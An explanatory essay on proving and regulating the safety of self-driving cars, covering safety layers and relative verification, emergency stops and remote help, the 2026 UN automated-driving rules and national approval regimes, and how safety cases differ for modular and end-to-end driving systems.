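Combining the outputs of the perception systems can introduce new faults. Uber's test car in 2018 ranked its cameras, radar and lidar by priority, and its label for Elaine Herzberg kept changing partly because the software switched which sensor it relied on most.

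### What relative verification leaves unproved

Relative verification suits a car with a safety layer. Engineers assume that the learned parts work correctly and prove that the conventional parts then do too. For the side road, they might assume that perception reports every vehicle within 100 metres, with its position correct to within half a metre and its speed to within 1 metre per second. They would allow for those errors in the deadline, then prove that the monitor always switches in time and that the trusted controller always stops the car short of the lane.

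The perception team can also learn from such a proof how accurate their software has to be, which is more useful than a general request to do well on test images. Sifakis and Harel think that, for a purist, such a proof is the best verification available for a system with both learned and model-based parts.

The safety layer makes relative verification much more valuable because engineers need to assume only that the monitor's and controller's perception is correct, not that the learned driver plans well. Without the layer, they would have to assume that the entire learned driver is correct, which would leave hardly anything to prove.

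The proof doesn't show how often the assumption holds. If perception errors violate it once every 10,000 hours, the proof alone can't support a claim that the crash rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour. The actual rate might be far lower, since most perception errors happen when nobody is in danger, but engineers would need other evidence to show that. The proof also applies only to the hazards its rules cover. A car with a verified monitor for approaching traffic could still drive into floodwater if nobody had written a rule about floods.

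### When the car stops or asks for help

Most safety layers stop the car as a last resort, but stopping can be dangerous. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 m/s, first sees it from 100 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², she hits it at about 56 km/h. A minimal-risk stop should therefore usually end on the shoulder. To get there, the trusted controller has to find the lane markings and a gap in the traffic, which will probably require learned perception again.

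Moving to the side can be the wrong choice too. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her several metres. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but the software didn't recognise that this one was different. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data would have included such a case. They also mention dozens of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in the city, which a car may do by stopping and waiting.

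Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped somewhere safe, for instance by confirming that a road is closed. They can't replace the trusted controller. Someone might take ten seconds to look at the video and answer, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 139 metres in that time. In the side-road example, the monitor had only 1.2 seconds. Staff can also fall behind when many cars ask for help at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.

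A driver in the car sees the road without a video delay, but she too needs time to understand the situation. If she needs ten seconds, a car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour has to alert her 300 metres in advance. It can do that for the end of a motorway or for roadworks on its map, but not for a gap that it has just misjudged.

Sifakis and Harel add that if she notices a problem and takes over unprompted, the car must be in a situation she can control at once. If she takes over 1.6 seconds after the car leaves the side road, the car is moving at more than 3 metres per second and its front bumper is about 40 centimetres from the lane. Even if she brakes immediately, it will stop partly in the lane.

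## What must a company prove before its cars may drive themselves?

In the European Union, a carmaker can't sell a new model until a national authority has approved it. In the United States, the carmaker itself certifies that the model meets federal standards, and the regulator may check later. Lawmakers set up both systems when a person drove every car, so the vehicle rules covered equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, while the driving test assessed the driver.

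The choice of regulatory system makes little difference for brakes. American and European rules both require a passenger car to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres, which can be checked on a test track. Nobody has an equivalent test for driving well. An American company launching a driverless taxi has to certify the brakes and lights but not the driving, because no federal standard covers how the taxi drives. The name "self-certification" is therefore slightly misleading. NHTSA can investigate after the launch and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

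### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS) with largely the same technical content. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, a country can apply the global text through either approval or self-certification. A country can also decline to apply it, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that one which can't fit the text into its own law only has to explain why in writing.

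Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and learning from incidents. The company must also write the safety case, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). After launch, the company must monitor its cars and report what happens.

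An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, companies choose how to apply the standard and must explain their choice. One option is to compare the car with a model of a reference driver.

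The choice of reference driver can decide whether an ADS passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 33 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. A reference driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 30 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs 37 metres and hits her. If the ADS also hits her, it fails when compared with the first driver but passes when compared with the second.

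### Who checks what, in late 2026

| | Who examines the ADS | Main evidence | Safety level named | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody before launch; NHTSA afterwards | Certificate for the vehicle standards; crash reports | None for driving | Company releases them freely, but must report a fix for a safety defect as a recall |
| California | The state's motor vehicle department, plus its utilities commission for paid rides | Permit applications, with the company's statement that its tests satisfied it | Safe for public roads, in the company's judgement | Major changes, such as a larger area, need permission |
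| European Union | A national approval authority | Safety documents, tests and an audit of the company | No unreasonable risk | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Evidence that the car drives itself safely and legally | Careful and competent human drivers | A named company must keep the car up to the standard |
| China | The industry ministry | Approval of each model; detailed standards in preparation | Expected to follow the UN text | Ministry approves updates to automated driving |

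American federal policy is moving towards fewer obstacles and somewhat more oversight. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) counts eight planned changes to adapt ten vehicle standards to automated cars. Companies can already apply for exemptions from these standards, for example to leave out the steering wheel, but normally for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calls for an end to "restrictive deployment caps", a pilot programme that would override state laws, and mandatory safety management systems. For now, NHTSA offers only voluntary guidance. Its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency last issued a full version in 2017 and is replacing it chapter by chapter.

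California fills part of the gap by requiring separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering rides to the public. The state can suspend a permit quickly, but the company still does most of the evaluation of its own software.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it included an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the American average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and ten times Sifakis's figure for failures. To show from driving records alone that its cars meet this target, a company would need 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo has driven less than a third of that distance, so a company applying for approval needs a safety argument in addition to its driving record.

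Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same human comparison as the UN. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), on low-speed automated vehicles, proposes separate safety cases from the manufacturer and the operator. This division is sensible because the operator, for instance, is responsible for having enough remote staff on duty during a power cut.

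China's ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use on named stretches of road. The ministry is now speeding up work on mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that will be more detailed than the UN text, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*.

### End-to-end systems and updates

The UN texts, the EU's 2022 regulation and the British Act set no separate requirements for end-to-end systems, but that may change. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the problems such systems raise, decide whether the systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The concerns in its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, are that regulators can't see how such a system decides, may not be able to reproduce a failure, and may struggle to find the cause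 of a crash.

The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which its mandate requires to be technology neutral. It could do so by requiring every company to reproduce and explain failures, whatever architecture its cars use. Companies with modular designs would find this easier, though the learned parts of those designs would cause some of the same problems as end-to-end systems.

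The rules for updates are also unfinished. An existing UN regulation requires carmakers to check whether each update affects an approval, but the working group has yet to decide how large a change to an ADS should trigger a new review. The Netherlands has suggested certifying the company's process for collecting data, training and testing, so that authorities needn't approve each new model. This would suit a developer that retrains every month. But it would also remove the outside check on each new version, and one round of training can alter almost any of a network's behaviour, so the process would have to include strong tests of every version.

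### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known guide to writing one for a driverless car is UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020. It gives the company long lists of topics to address and requires an independent assessor to check the work, but it doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark.

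Each claim in the case needs an argument that connects it to evidence. If the claim is "The car stops for red lights" and the evidence is a thousand successful stops, the company has to explain why those stops represent the red lights the car will encounter. Safety engineers call anything that would undermine a claim a defeater. If all thousand stops took place in daylight, darkness is a possible defeater, and the company has to test at night or narrow the claim.

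### Yielding to pedestrians, argued twice

Suppose a company claims that its car fails to yield to a pedestrian on a marked crossing less than once in a million encounters on city streets with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car needs 26 metres to stop if it responds within half a second and brakes at 5 m/s².

With a modular stack, the company can divide the claim among the parts:

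1. Perception reports the pedestrian at least 30 metres before the crossing.
2. Prediction allows for her walking into the car's path.
3. Planning always chooses to stop for her.
4. The brakes stop the car within 26 metres.

The company might allow perception to fail in eight of every ten million encounters, and prediction and the brakes in one each. If it proves that planning never fails, the total failure rate is at most one in a million. Adding the rates is valid even if the failures share causes, unlike multiplying them, as engineers do for redundant systems.

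Perception is the hardest part to prove. Its share of the allowed failure rate is 0.0000008 serious misses per encounter. To be 95 per cent confident that perception meets this limit, the company needs about 3.75 million representative encounters without a serious miss (3 ÷ 0.0000008). It can use recordings, because perception only has to report what is in the images, whatever the car does next. It can also test new versions on the same recordings, but the recordings become weaker evidence once developers have tuned the software to them. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety argument for a learned component.

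An end-to-end system may have no separate perception component to test, so the company has to divide the claim by situation: day and night, dry and wet, adults and children, people in plain view and people behind a van. It then needs about three million encounters in which the network controls the car. Recordings are less useful because the recorded scene doesn't change when the network drives differently. The company therefore needs a closed-loop simulator, and it has to add a claim that the simulator's images are realistic enough.

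| | Modular stack | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | If every part does its job, the car yields | The car yields in every type of encounter tested, and those types cover the road |
| Best evidence before launch | Recorded encounters for perception, a proof for planning, track tests of the brakes | Simulated encounters, with a sample repeated on a track |
| Possible defeaters | Perception loses the pedestrian for a second; information disappears between parts | Nobody listed a type of encounter; simulated images mislead the network or help it |
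| After an update | Retest the changed part and everything that depends on it | Rerun all the tests |

The safety case for a modular system is easier to check than one for an end-to-end system, but it can fail where the modules connect. In Uber's fatal crash, the perception module detected Elaine Herzberg, but the prediction module then lost her earlier positions. Testing the whole car could have revealed this fault, so a company with a modular system needs to do that as well as test each module. A company with an end-to-end system can make part of the modular safety case by adding a separate pedestrian guard with its own sensors.

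After launch, the company can test the claim on many more encounters. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, with one such encounter per mile, would have about four failures a week if its rate were exactly one in a million. Ten failures in a week would be strong evidence against the claim. The failures are hard to count, because a car that never detects a pedestrian won't record that it failed to yield. To find them, the company would have to search its recordings with different software and follow up complaints.

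### Sifakis's objection to self-certification

According to SciLogs, Sifakis said in his 2019 lecture that self-certification and frequent changes to critical software are among the ways self-driving cars depart from aircraft and railway engineering practice. These two practices make each other worse, because the company that decides whether its car is ready also profits from launching it, and it makes that decision again with every update.

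Government approval is only a partial remedy. American aviation has the kind of certification that Sifakis admires, yet the regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator examining an end-to-end network will also depend heavily on the developer, which has the data, the simulator and most of the experts.

An authority could get independent evidence by running its own tests on the car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists and proposes one with two parts. The first resembles a driving test and examines each skill at several levels of danger. The second uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate. Neither part requires access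 to the software's internals, so both work for model-based and end-to-end systems. The accuracy of the crash-rate estimate would still depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

Sifakis's complaint about updates is strong for updates that let a car do something new, but weaker for repairs. If a fault causes one serious crash a month and approval of the repair takes three months, three crashes happen during the wait. Regulators could let a company restrict its cars immediately, for example by keeping them off roads that flood, but require a review before it enlarges the operational design domain (ODD) or replaces the network.

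### What would waiting cost?

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and about 36,000 people die in crashes. If self-driving cars had half the human death rate and grew over ten years from almost nothing to a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 1,800 deaths in the tenth year. If the whole rollout were delayed by a year, each year's reduction in deaths would come a year later, and the tenth year's would fall outside the decade. About 1,800 more people would therefore die over that period.

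This is a serious argument against demanding proof of 10⁻⁸, which could take decades. It is much weaker against a few months of review, especially if the company can build cars and prepare cities in the meantime. It also assumes that the cars are safer, which the company has to show.

Staged deployment lets a company test how safe its cars are while limiting the risk. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about 11 extra deaths in a billion miles, and injuries would reveal the problem long before the fleet had driven that far. A company can also release updates in stages. If a new version had five times Waymo's present rate of injury crashes, it would cause about 14 such crashes a week across a fleet that drives four million miles a week, but only one or two if it ran on a tenth of the cars. If engineers needed a week to trace the first crash and withdraw the update, the smaller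 release would prevent about a dozen injury crashes.

People walking near the cars never agreed to take part in the trial, which is a good reason to require the company to make its case to an outside party first. Regulators also need honest and complete reports. NHTSA has asked to keep its crash-reporting rules for another three years in a streamlined form. This would reduce companies' work but might leave out minor incidents that give early warning.

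After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California's regulator suspended the company's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had at first withheld the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.
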